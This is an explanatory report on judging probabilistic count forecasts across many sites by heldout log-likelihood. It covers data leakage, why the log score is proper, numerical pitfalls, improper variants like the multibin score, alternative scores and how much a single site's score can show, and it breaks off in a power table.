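# Comparing probabilistic count forecasts across many sites by heldout log-likelihood

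## Count forecasts, sites and heldout data

Count forecasting predicts how many events will happen at a place during a period, such as how many parcels customers will collect from a shop tomorrow, how many influenza cases doctors will report next week, or how many earthquakes will occur in one cell of a map. Forecasters often do this for hundreds or thousands of places, called sites, at once. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible count (0, 1, 2 and so on). These probabilities add up to 1 and form the predictive distribution. Two models can be compared on heldout counts, which played no part in fitting or choosing the models. A model's heldout log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the counts that occurred. The model with the higher heldout log-likelihood made better forecasts for that period by that measure.

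Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give the usual reason for forecasting a whole distribution, which is that forecasts reduce uncertainty but generally do not remove it. They also adopt the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that one should judge forecasts only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, whatever produced the forecasts. One can therefore evaluate a spreadsheet average and a neural network in the same way.

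### Two models and 400 sites

Suppose a courier firm runs 400 pick-up points and wants a forecast each evening of the next day's parcel count at each one. Model B takes each site's average over the past year and adjusts it for the day of the week. Model A also uses holidays, recent trends and the weather forecast. The firm compares them on 56 days of data that neither model's builders have used, which gives 22,400 heldout counts. A site's volume is the number of events expected there over the heldout period, and it largely determines how informative that site's score is. A city-centre site handles about 60 parcels a day, so its volume is 3,360. A village shop gets a parcel about every hundred days, so its volume is 0.56, and more likely than not it will receive no parcels in the heldout period.

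Write y(s,t) for the count at site s on day t, and pA(k) and pB(k) for the probabilities that the two models gave to a count of k at that site on that day. The log score of model A on that count is log pA(y(s,t)), and the score difference is

d(s,t) = log pA(y(s,t)) − log pB(y(s,t)).

A positive value favours model A. The difference is in nats because the log-likelihoods use natural logarithms. A difference of 0.1 nats means that model A gave the actual count about 10.5% more probability than model B did, and a difference of 1 nat means 2.7 times as much. Many papers reverse the sign and treat the log score as a penalty. This report flips the sign of log scores quoted from those papers so that higher is better.

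The firm must score both models on the same counts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations, since some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. If model B has no forecast for a shop that opened last month, the firm must leave that shop out of both models' scores.

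Real comparisons can be much larger than this, with a much higher share of zero counts. *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compared five models of Italian earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above on 8,993 grid cells. Each model issued a new seven-day forecast on each of 5,514 days, which makes about 49.6 million forecast cases per model. The count was zero in the vast majority of them.

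### The Poisson and negative binomial distributions

Most count models end in one of two formulas. The Poisson distribution describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady rate. With mean μ, it gives a count of k the probability

P(k) = exp(−μ) · μ^k / k!

Its variance equals its mean, so a Poisson forecast of 60 parcels comes with a standard deviation of 7.7 whether or not the site is that regular. Real counts usually vary more than this, because the rate itself moves for reasons outside the model: a local sale, or a road closure. Variance larger than the mean is called overdispersion. The negative binomial distribution allows for it with a second number, the dispersion parameter r:

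P(k) = Γ(k + r) / (Γ(r) · k!) · (r / (r + μ))^r · (μ / (r + μ))^k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The mean is still μ and the variance is μ + μ²/r. A small r means a wide spread, and as r grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. Some authors use the reciprocal, α = 1/r, instead. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals*, from 2026, uses the same formula in this form. Anyone who copies a dispersion value from one program to another should check whether it is r or α.

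The choice matters most in the tails. With a mean of 2 and r = 1, the negative binomial has variance 6 where the Poisson has 2:

| Actual count | Poisson probability | Negative binomial probability | Score difference, negative binomial minus Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.333 | +0.90 nats |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.148 | −0.60 nats |
| 8 | 0.00086 | 0.0130 | +2.72 nats |

The Poisson forecast scores slightly better on ordinary days and much worse on the occasional day with eight parcels. The distinction also matters far more at busy sites, because the extra variance grows with the square of the mean. With r = 10, the city-centre site has a variance of 420 instead of 60. The village shop, with a mean of 0.01, has a variance of 0.01001 instead of 0.01, so the two distributions are practically the same.

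*Fall Risk Assessment Tools for Elderly Living in the Community* (2015) compares Poisson and negative binomial forecasts of the number of falls that older people have. The Poisson forecasts understated the uncertainty, so too many outcomes fell in the tails of their predictive distributions. The negative binomial forecasts did not have this problem. *Roaches cross-validation case study*, a worked example, treats further checks as unnecessary because the real roach counts were so much more dispersed than data simulated from the fitted model. Overdispersion is relative to a model's mean, so counts that look overdispersed around a yearly average may be close to Poisson once the model includes the day of the week.

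### Why the heldout counts come from later

A flexible model can reproduce its training counts very closely, including their noise, so its score on those counts is a poor measure of how well it forecasts. Holding out random days is also a poor test, because the training data would include the days before and after each heldout day. The model could interpolate between them, which it cannot do when forecasting. For this reason, the dominant practice in time series work is to split the data by date, as Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*.

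The forecast origin is the last moment whose data a forecast may use. If the courier firm used a single origin, it would forecast all 56 days on the evening before day 1, and the last forecast would look eight weeks ahead. With a rolling origin, it forecasts day 1, adds that day's counts to the data, forecasts day 2, and so on, which is how the model will run in practice. The firm can refit the model at each step, or it can keep the fitted parameters and update only the recent counts the model takes as input, which takes less computation.

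Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, tried both short and long horizons on weekly counts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland from 2000 to 2016. They kept the last 213 weeks for one-week-ahead forecasts. They also issued forecasts for the following 30 weeks from the start of December in each of the last four seasons. Their mean log scores, with the sign turned round, were:

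| Method | One week ahead | Up to 30 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| hhh4 (negative binomial epidemic model) | −7.71 | −9.25 |
| glarma (negative binomial time series model) | −7.71 | −9.12 |
| arima (classical time series model) | −7.73 | −8.88 |
| prophet (Facebook's forecasting tool) | −8.03 | −8.91 |
| naive (same calendar week in earlier years) | −8.06 | −8.86 |

The epidemic model ties for first on week-ahead forecasts but comes last on forecasts for the whole winter, where the naive forecast is best. Four winters are thin evidence for the winter ranking, but the reversal is still a good reason to choose the horizon based on how the forecast will be used. For example, a firm that plans its vans a day ahead should score day-ahead forecasts.

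The strictest design is to freeze the models and test them only on data gathered afterward, as the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability does in its prospective tests of earthquake models. Few firms will wait that long, and most comparisons use past data, where it is easy to accidentally give a model information from after the forecast date.

### How leakage arises

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines data leakage as model development receiving information that is unavailable for the target prediction. Whether information is available depends on when the forecast is made. If Model A makes its forecast this evening, it may use the current weather forecast for tomorrow but not tomorrow's measured rainfall, even if both are later stored in the same database. A common symptom of leakage is a score that gets much worse when the analyst splits the data by date.

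With many sites, the least obvious way for heldout data to leak into training is through shared dates. A storm or a holiday affects counts at every site, so training data from one site can carry information about the same days at another. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport ridership in Madrid in 2024. It tested two models on metro counts, which were in neither model's training data. Both models were trained on data from buses, trains and roads, but one model's data stopped before the test period and the other's ran through it. The mean absolute error on the metro counts was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, an apparent improvement of 43% that would disappear in real use.

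That was close to a worst case, since nearly all the training series resembled the test series. Meyer and colleagues then tested a more diluted form of the same effect by forecasting the S&P 500 share index through the crash of early 2020. Their leaky training set differed from the clean one in only seven of 484 series, which were other stock indices that continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the leaky model's average error was about 190, against 217 for the clean model, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two performed about equally. So holding out whole sites is not enough, and neither is using a cut-off date that differs from site to site. Meyer and colleagues want every test observation to come later than the latest training observation of any model in the comparison. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) warns of a smaller mistake with the same effect, which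 is cutting a series into overlapping training windows before splitting it by date. Windows near the boundary then carry future values into training.

Revised counts can also leak later information into a forecast. Suppose that on Tuesday a health agency lists 40 cases for Monday, and two weeks later late reports raise the figure to 55. A replay that feeds 55 into Wednesday's forecast uses a number nobody had on Wednesday. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for strict reconstruction of past data as it stood at each point in time, including revisions. Both models should be scored against the same version of the final counts, and the write-up should specify which version.

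The most common leak is probably tuning on the test period, which looks harmless. Suppose the builders of model A try 20 variants and report the one with the best heldout log-likelihood. If all 20 are equally good and their totals vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 nats, the winner's total will average about 19 nats above its true level when the variation is independent. Variants of one model share much of this chance variation, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favors model A on average. Making these choices, including the value of r, on an earlier block of dates and scoring the heldout period once avoids the bias.

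Heldout data are harder to guarantee for models pretrained on large collections of public data. Meyer and colleagues checked 401 datasets against 22 such forecasting models and found that only 6% had not been used to train any of them. The safest test data for these models are counts from after every model's training cut-off.

### Why the logarithm

A score for probability forecasts should be proper, meaning that it gives forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe. Glenn Brier worked on this problem in 1950, and I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with first stating the condition clearly, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 review became the standard reference, and Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*,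 brought together proper scores and related checks for counts.

Let q be the true distribution of a count and p any forecast. A scoring rule is proper if, when counts come from q, no forecast p has a higher expected score than q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

Some natural scores reward overconfidence. Suppose the count at a site will be 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the observed count. A forecast with the true probabilities scores 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 scores 0.53. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the forecast with the true probabilities averages −0.898 and the exaggerated one −1.003, so exaggerating lowers the average score by about 0.105 nats.

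That this always happens takes three lines to show. The expected loss from forecasting p when the truth is q is

Σ q(k) log q(k) − Σ q(k) log p(k) = Σ q(k) log( q(k) / p(k) ).

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Since log x is never more than x − 1,

Σ q(k) log( p(k) / q(k) ) ≤ Σ q(k) ( p(k) / q(k) − 1 ) = Σ p(k) − 1 ≤ 0,

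where the sums run over the counts that can occur. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is never below zero, and it equals zero only when p and q agree everywhere. The log score is therefore strictly proper. The divergence becomes infinite if a model gives probability zero to a count that can happen, as model B would at a village shop with no parcels in the past year and hence a Poisson mean of zero.

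A's expected score minus B's equals the divergence from q to pB minus the divergence from q to pA. The term that depends only on q cancels, so q, the unknown true distribution, does not have to be estimated. On average, the model with the smaller divergence from q scores higher, even when both models are wrong.

The log score also depends only on the probability of the count that occurred. With more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper score with this property, as Shuford and colleagues showed in 1966 and José Bernardo in 1979. If s(p) is a smooth score for an outcome with forecast probability p, reporting the true probabilities can be optimal only if p · s′(p) is the same for every outcome. With three outcomes, one probability can stay fixed while the other two change, so this value must be constant, and s must be a multiple of log p plus a term that the forecast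 cannot affect. With two outcomes, one probability determines the other, so this argument does not apply and other proper scores qualify.

Whether this property is desirable is debatable. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that reward forecasts for putting probability close to the observed value. If eight parcels arrive, the log score is the same for a forecast centred on seven and one centred on zero, provided both gave eight the same probability. The ranked probability score does distinguish them. It sums the squared differences between the cumulative probabilities of the forecast and those of the outcome, and is measured in counts.

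Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data. In the Italian earthquake comparison, Brehmer and colleagues scored expected counts with a formula that matches the Poisson log-likelihood, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. A weighted average of three models came first, at −2.69 per daily forecast against −2.71 for the best single model. Under squared error, where lower is better, the single model did better than the average, at 0.8407 against 0.8421. The margins are small, but the order changed, so the courier firm should choose its score before anyone looks at the results.

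## Computing the heldout log-likelihood of a count forecast

The courier firm's method for computing the probability that a model assigned to an observed count depends on the model's output, which may be a formula with fitted parameters, many draws of those parameters, many simulated counts, or a few quantiles.

### Forecasts given as a formula

With a formula, the firm can work in logarithms from the start. The Poisson formula becomes

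log P(k) = k · log μ − μ − log Γ(k + 1)

and the negative binomial formula becomes

log P(k) = log Γ(k + r) − log Γ(r) − log Γ(k + 1) + r · log( r / (r + μ) ) + k · log( μ / (r + μ) ).

Calculating P(k) and then taking its logarithm can fail at busy sites. In double precision, exp(−800) rounds to zero, so a Poisson forecast with a mean of 800 would score minus infinity whatever the observed count.

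Suppose two models both expect 4 parcels a day at a site. One uses a Poisson distribution and the other a negative binomial with r = 2.

| Actual count | Poisson probability | Negative binomial probability | Poisson log score | Negative binomial log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.110 | −1.63 | −2.21 |
| 12 | 0.00064 | 0.0111 | −7.35 | −4.50 |

If the site receives 4, 3, 5, 4, 6, 2 and 4 parcels in a week, the heldout log-likelihood totals −12.57 nats for the Poisson forecasts and −15.68 for the negative binomial forecasts, so the Poisson model leads by 3.11. If the last day brings 12 parcels instead of 4, the totals become −18.29 and −17.97, and the negative binomial model leads by 0.32. Its lead on the 12-parcel day alone is about five times the Poisson model's lead on a 4-parcel day.

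This is reasonable if such days are a real feature of the site. A day with 12 or more parcels should occur about once in 1,100 days under the Poisson forecast and about once in 26 under the negative binomial, so a site that has one every month does not follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. But a clerk who scans a delivery twice can cause the same reversal, so the firm should check the largest single contributions to a total before trusting it.

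Totals in nats are hard to picture. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* that the exponential of the mean log score is the geometric average of the probabilities the forecasts gave to the observed outcomes. In the ordinary week that average is 16.6% for the Poisson model and 10.6% for the negative binomial. In the week with the surprise it is 7.3% for the Poisson and 7.7% for the negative binomial.

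### Forecasts given as draws of the parameters

A Bayesian model does not settle on one value of μ. Its fitting program returns many draws from the posterior, which is the distribution of parameter values that remain plausible after the model has seen the training data. The forecast is the average of the distributions that these draws imply. With M draws θ1 to θM, the log score of a count y is

log( (1/M) · Σ P(y | θm) ).

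The probabilities must be averaged before the logarithm is taken, because the reverse order gives a different score. *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models* (2026) applies the same formula to simulated disease counts and subtracts one model's score from the other's on each simulated dataset.

It is easy to average the logarithms of the probabilities by mistake, instead of the probabilities themselves, because many programs store a log-likelihood for every draw. Suppose a Poisson model has only two draws of the mean, 2 and 6, and the observed count is 12. The draws give that count probabilities of 0.0000012 and 0.0113. Their average is 0.0056, and its logarithm, −5.18, is the correct score. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −13.67 and −4.49, which average to −9.08. A model with the mean fixed at 4 would score −7.35,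 so the mistake makes the two-draw model look 1.73 nats worse than the fixed-mean model when it is 2.17 nats better.

The slip also consistently favors models that ignore their uncertainty. For a Poisson model with drawn mean λ, the average of the logarithms is y times the average of log λ, minus the average of λ, minus log y!. The average of log λ is never above the logarithm of the average λ, so whatever count occurs, this wrong score is never higher than the score of a model that uses only the average λ. The inlabru package's worked example on CRAN, the R package archive, describes the same problem for squared error, where a model with an artificially small posterior variance can get a better average score.

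To avoid rounding very small probabilities to zero, the user guide of the statistics program Stan recommends a calculation known as log-sum-exp. If ℓm is the log-probability under draw m and ℓmax is the largest of them, the score is

ℓmax + log Σ exp(ℓm − ℓmax) − log M.

In the example this is −4.49 + log(1 + 0.0001) − log 2, or −5.18 again. The sample program in Stan's *Held-Out Evaluation and Cross-Validation* adds up the log-probabilities of the whole test set within each draw before averaging over draws, so it computes the joint log-likelihood of all the test counts. This can differ a lot from the sum of the separate scores. With the same two draws and heldout counts of 1 and 7, the separate scores add up to −4.60 and the joint score is −6.51, because one rate is unlikely to produce both counts. If the firm refits the model after the first count, the second forecast uses that count and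 the two daily scores add up to the joint score. The firm needs a score for every site and day, so it should average over draws separately for each count, for both models.

A finite number of draws adds noise and a bias. The average probability is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm curves downwards. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, give the approximate size of the bias as

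−Var(p̂) / (2p²),

where p is the true predictive probability and p̂ its estimate from the draws. The variance of the log score is about twice the size of that bias. Both are largest for outliers, since only a few extreme draws give an outlying count any real probability and a modest sample may contain none of them.

The negative binomial forecast above shows how fast this grows. It is a Poisson forecast whose mean follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 4, so one can estimate its log score from draws of the mean and compare the estimate with the exact value. With 1,000 independent draws, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 nats for a count of 4, 0.07 for a count of 12 and 0.23 for a count of 20. The bias is below 0.03 nats in all three cases. Draws from the usual Markov chain samplers are correlated, so 1,000 of them give a less precise estimate than 1,000 independent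 draws.

That is tolerable here, but Gustafsson and Villani show that the error grows exponentially with the squared distance of the outlier and gets worse in models with many dimensions, enough to change which model scores best. Because the bias is always downward, it also favors a model that has a formula over one that relies on draws. They recommend estimating the log-likelihood of the test period as the difference between two log marginal likelihoods, one for all the data and one for the training data alone. This needs a reliable way to compute marginal likelihoods. An improvement that takes less computation is to integrate out part of the uncertainty exactly where possible, for example by using the negative binomial formula instead of averaging over drawn Poisson rates. *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity* leaves this error out of its reported uncertainty because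 it is negligible next to the variation between the 200 simulated datasets per scenario. The firm can check whether its own error is negligible by repeating the calculation with a second set of draws.

### Forecasts given as simulated counts

Some programs only return simulated outcomes, such as 1,000 possible parcel counts for tomorrow. The obvious estimate of the probability of 12 parcels is the share of simulations that equal 12. If none do, the share is zero and the log score is minus infinity, as Held and Meyer warn. The chance of this is 33% with 100 simulations from the negative binomial forecast and 53% with 1,000 simulations from the Poisson forecast. Over 22,400 heldout counts, it is almost certain to happen at least once, which is enough to make a model's total log score minus infinity.

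The best remedy is to use the parameters behind the simulated counts. Most simulators first draw parameters and then draw a count from a Poisson or negative binomial distribution with those parameters. If the program saves the parameters, the firm can average the conditional probabilities as in the previous section, without using the simulated counts. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) compared the options in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* and favour this one. They also show that approximating the log score from simulated outcomes is reliable only under fairly strict conditions, whereas the ranked probability score needs very few and can be computed directly from the raw simulations.

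If the parameters are gone, or the model is a simulation with no formula at the end, the simulated counts need smoothing. A kernel density estimate, which spreads each simulated value over its neighbourhood, is the standard tool for continuous quantities, and Held and Meyer list it as a possible remedy. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, consider it potentially so unsuitable for integers that their package does not calculate a log score for simulated counts at all. A simple alternative is to mix the simulated shares with a broad distribution g that covers every count:

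p(k) = (1 − ε) · n(k)/M + ε · g(k)

Here n(k) is the number of simulations equal to k. With ε = 0.01, the mixture's score is never more than about 0.01 nats below the log of the raw share, and it is never minus infinity. But when no simulation matches, the score is log ε + log g(k), so changing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the score by 2.3 nats on every such count. The firm must therefore fix ε and g on the training dates, because choosing them after seeing the heldout counts would let it tune the result.

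Forecasting competitions have often set a floor on the score instead. *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge* reports on forecasts of severe West Nile virus disease in US counties in 2020, where the organisers raised any log score below −10 to −10. FluSight, the influenza competitions run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used the same floor. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that a floor makes the score improper. If a count occurred that a forecaster had thought had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the forecaster would score −11.5 for reporting that probability but −10 for reporting zero. The mixture above avoids this problem because it changes the forecast before the outcome is known and leaves the score unchanged.

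### Forecasts given as quantiles

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions for the United States, asked each team for 23 quantiles, from the 1% to the 99%. These quantiles don't give the probability of the exact count observed, which the log score requires. An analyst could interpolate between the quantiles but, as Bracher and colleagues explain, would have to make up the shape of the tails beyond them. Observations in the tails affect the average log score most, and with 50 states, even a perfectly calibrated model will have about one observation a week outside its 98% interval.

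The usual substitute is the interval score. For an interval from l to u that should contain the count with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (l − y) if y is below l, or (u − l) + (2/α) · (y − u) if y is above u,

and just the width u − l if the count falls inside. Lower is better. In the running example, the 80% interval runs from 2 to 7 for the Poisson forecast and from 0 to 9 for the negative binomial. If 4 parcels arrive, they score 5 and 9. If 12 arrive, they score 5 + 10 × 5 = 55 and 9 + 10 × 3 = 39. The weighted interval score averages this over several intervals, each multiplied by α/2, and adds half the absolute error of the median. With many evenly spaced intervals it approaches the ranked probability score.

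If only one of two models delivers quantiles, the firm should read the same quantiles off the other model and score both this way.

### Errors that leave a plausible-looking number

A forecast mean of zero can cause an error that is harder to notice than an infinite score. When the observed count is also zero, some programs evaluate 0 · log 0 as "not a number", and a later step may silently drop that row from one model's total. For a shop with no parcels in the training year, a simple repair is to add half a parcel to the year's total, which gives a daily mean of 0.5/365, or 0.00137. A day with one parcel then scores −6.59 nats, and 56 days with none score −0.08 nats in total. Partial pooling, which estimates each site's rate as a compromise between its own data and the average of all sites, avoids the zero with less guesswork.

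A continuous density on integer counts is more dangerous, because a density has no upper limit, while the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. At a shop with 56 empty days, a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.001 would score 5.99 nats a day, or 335 in total, when a perfect forecast of the counts scores 0. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2005 showing that this trick can make the test log-likelihood arbitrarily large. The remedy is to score each count k by the forecast probability between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5, or by all the probability below 0.5 when k is zero. If a model forecasts log(y + 1) with a continuous density, that density must be divided by y + 1 to convert it to a density over parcel counts. Omitting this step adds 4.1 nats to the score of every day with 60 parcels.

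The last of these errors is dropping constants. The term log y! does not depend on any parameter, so fitting programs often leave it out to save time. Bansal, Krueger and Graham (2020), in *Fast Bayesian Estimation of Spatial Count Data Models*, write out the full negative binomial likelihood with its y! and later work with a version that is only proportional to it, which is fine for estimation. Leaving the term out is also harmless for scoring if both models lack it, as in the Italian earthquake comparison. But if only one model's log-likelihood includes it, the other model scores 3.2 nats too high for a count of 4 and 188.6 nats too high for a count of 60. At the city-centre site, the error would exceed 10,000 nats over 56 days.

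You can catch most of these mistakes by computing the score of every count from 0 to some large number, for each of a few sites and days, and checking that the exponentials of the scores sum to 1. The sum is 399 for the narrow normal density, and it grows without limit for a Poisson formula without the factorial. For a normal density with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the sum is about 0.99 and the scores are nearly right.

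### The multibin log score

Because the log score gives no credit for near misses, the FluSight organisers used a variant called the multibin log score until the 2018–19 season. Teams gave probabilities to narrow bins, such as steps of 0.1 percentage points in the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness. The score was the logarithm of the total probability in the observed bin and its d neighbours on either side:

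log( p(y − d) + … + p(y) + … + p(y + d) )

The organisers set d to 5 bins for the illness share and to 1 week for the timing of the season's start and peak. They wanted an accuracy measure that was meaningful to health officials and changed little when the data were later revised.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows that the score is improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 with probability 1/3 each. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected score of (log 2/3 + log 1 + log 2/3)/3 = −0.270. Claiming to be certain of week 4 gives a score of 0 in all three cases.

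His general argument starts by replacing each probability in a forecast with the average of itself and its d neighbours on either side. The multibin score equals the ordinary log score of this blurred forecast plus the constant log(2d + 1). Since the ordinary log score is proper, a forecaster does best when the blurred forecast matches her beliefs, so she should submit a forecast sharper than her beliefs. For example, if d = 1 and she believes weeks 2 to 6 have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, her best submission puts one half on week 3, one half on week 5 and nothing on week 4, the week she thinks most likely.

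Bracher then applied this to real forecasts from the 2016–17 season by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The distorted versions scored better on all seven targets. For the illness share one week ahead, the mean multibin score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, although the distorted forecasts consisted of spikes with gaps between them. He doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose, but a team that tunes its model to maximise the official score could drift toward such distortions without knowing it. The CDC changed its scoring from the 2019–20 season in response to this criticism and the reply to it, according to *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*.

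A firm has the same problem if it counts forecasts within five parcels as correct. To give credit for near misses, it can use a proper score that takes distance into account, such as the weighted interval score. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 FluSight models from 2016–17 in several ways, the weighted interval score had a correlation of 0.88 with the multibin score but only 0.34 with the ordinary log score.

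### What the log score does not measure

A model with a smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth does not necessarily have a more accurate mean. Deshpande and colleagues constructed a clean example with continuous data. They simulated 100,000 training points around a straight line with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise. One model had the right line but assumed normal noise. The other had the right noise but a line that was 0.45 too high at the origin. On 395,000 test points they found:

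| Model | Mean test log-likelihood (higher is better) | Root mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, normal noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Shifted line, Laplace noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

The standard error of each log-likelihood was 0.002, so chance does not explain the disagreement. Both models were wrong in some way. A firm that only wants the expected number of parcels should prefer the first model.

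The score also does not show that a model's parameters are right. In another of their examples, the noise varied in a way the model did not allow for. Making the posterior for the slope artificially wider raised the test log-likelihood, because the wider forecasts covered more of the data. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.63–1.07 under the exact posterior and −0.29–1.99 under the best-scoring approximation, which includes zero, so an analyst using the approximation would no longer have concluded that the slope differed from zero. Similarly, a better score for model A is weak evidence about how much rain reduces parcel collections.

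### When another proper score suits the purpose better

Besides the ranked probability score, the main alternative for counts is the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

((y − μ) / σ)² + 2 log σ

This version is from R Documentation's *Predictive Model Assessment with Proper Scoring Rules*, and lower scores are better. It is convenient for simulated counts because a mean and a variance are easy to estimate. But the formula comes from the normal distribution, and the CRAN example advises care with skewed forecasts, which always include those for small sites.

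The two forecasts with a mean of 4 show how differently these scores treat a surprise:

| Score | Count of 4: Poisson | Count of 4: negative binomial | Count of 12: Poisson | Count of 12: negative binomial | Ordinary days that one surprise outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.63 | −2.21 | −7.35 | −4.50 | 4.9 |
| Ranked probability score (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 6.89 | 6.36 | 1.5 |
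| Dawid-Sebastiani score (lower is better) | 1.39 | 2.48 | 17.39 | 7.82 | 8.7 |

The ranked probability score grows only in proportion to the distance of an outlier, so it penalises light tails only mildly. Two FluSight models in the comparison by Bracher and colleagues had accurate centres but much too light tails. They did fairly well on the interval scores and exceptionally badly on the log score. All the scores agreed on the three best models. The ranked probability score is also easy to compute wrongly, because its sum runs over all counts and programs must cut it off somewhere. In the CRAN example, the author's check shows that for one test point only 43% of the forecast's probability lay below the cut-off. The ranked probability score also weights busy and quiet sites differently from the log score.

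In Held and Meyer's influenza forecasts for whole winters, the ranking of the models depended heavily on the choice of score. The epidemic model hhh4 ranked last on the log score but second on the Dawid-Sebastiani score. The glarma model had the smallest squared error but the worst Dawid-Sebastiani score, because its forecasts were far too uncertain. Held and Meyer recommend computing several scores.

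The purpose of the forecast should determine which score counts most. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast F, a negative binomial with mean 60 and r = 4, with a forecast G that has mean 80 and r = 10. If the count turns out to be 190, F has the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its tail is heavier, while G has the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9) because it lies closer to 190. They argue that G would have been more useful if the counts were hospital beds, since a hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Bosse and colleagues use the same example to reach the opposite recommendation, because a hospital would rather have an overcautious forecaster than an overconfident one, and the log score penalises overconfidence much more heavily.

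Both arguments are sound, but they concern different risks. A planner who always prepares for the 95% quantile can score that quantile directly, and G does better on that test, with a shortfall of 62 beds against 72. The log score is the better choice when nobody has settled how the forecasts will be used, or when users need the probabilities of rare counts. The courier firm needs those probabilities if it insures against days when a shop overflows.

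## How much one site's score can tell

At a single site, the worse model often gets the higher log score, because chance variation in the number of parcels can outweigh the difference in accuracy. How often this happens depends mainly on the site's volume and on how far apart the two forecasts are. The courier firm can estimate this frequency before scoring any forecasts.

### The score difference between two Poisson forecasts

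Suppose both models make Poisson forecasts, and their daily means for one site add up to a for model A and b for model B over the heldout period. On a day with k parcels and forecast means μA and μB, the score difference is k · log(μA/μB) − (μA − μB), since log k! cancels. If the ratio of the two means is the same every day, the daily differences add up to

D = y · log(a/b) − (a − b),

where y is the total number of parcels in the period.

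With a = 1,000 and b = 1,100, model A starts 100 nats ahead because its forecast is lower, and it loses 0.0953 nats relative to model B with each parcel. Model A therefore scores higher if the total is 1,049 or less. The break-even count is y = (a − b)/log(a/b), which is close to the midpoint between the two forecasts.

Let V be the site's true volume. If the counts are Poisson, y has mean V and variance V, and since D is a straight line in y,

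mean of D = V · log(a/b) − (a − b)

standard deviation of D = √V · |log(a/b)|.

The formula for the mean holds for any distribution with mean V, but the formula for the standard deviation requires the Poisson variance. Brehmer and colleagues likewise note that their earthquake scores compare expected counts without assuming that the counts are Poisson.

Now let model A be right, so that a = V, and let model B be too high by a fraction e, so that b = V(1 + e). The mean of D becomes V · (e − log(1 + e)). For small e, log(1 + e) is about e − e²/2, which gives

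mean ≈ V · e²/2, standard deviation ≈ e · √V, mean divided by standard deviation ≈ e · √V / 2.

The expected lead grows in proportion to a site's volume, but the noise grows only with the square root of the volume, so a busier site gives a clearer result.

O'Shaughnessy (2012), in *Comparing compact binary parameter distributions I*, derived the same mean and variance for gravitational-wave detectors, where the count is the number of mergers of objects such as black holes. He notes that the variance is about twice the mean and concludes that N detections can separate models whose expected counts differ by a fraction e of about 1/√(2N), which is 2.2% for 1,000 events. That figure leaves out constant factors, and the expected lead exceeds its standard deviation only when e is above 2/√N, or 6.3% for 1,000 events.

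### The volume needed to detect an error

If model A is right and model B's forecast is 10% too high, A's expected advantage is 0.1 − log 1.1 = 0.0047 nats per event. The standard deviation of A's total advantage is 0.095 nats times the square root of the expected number of events.

| Volume | Expected lead of A (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) | Ratio | Probability that A scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
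| 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
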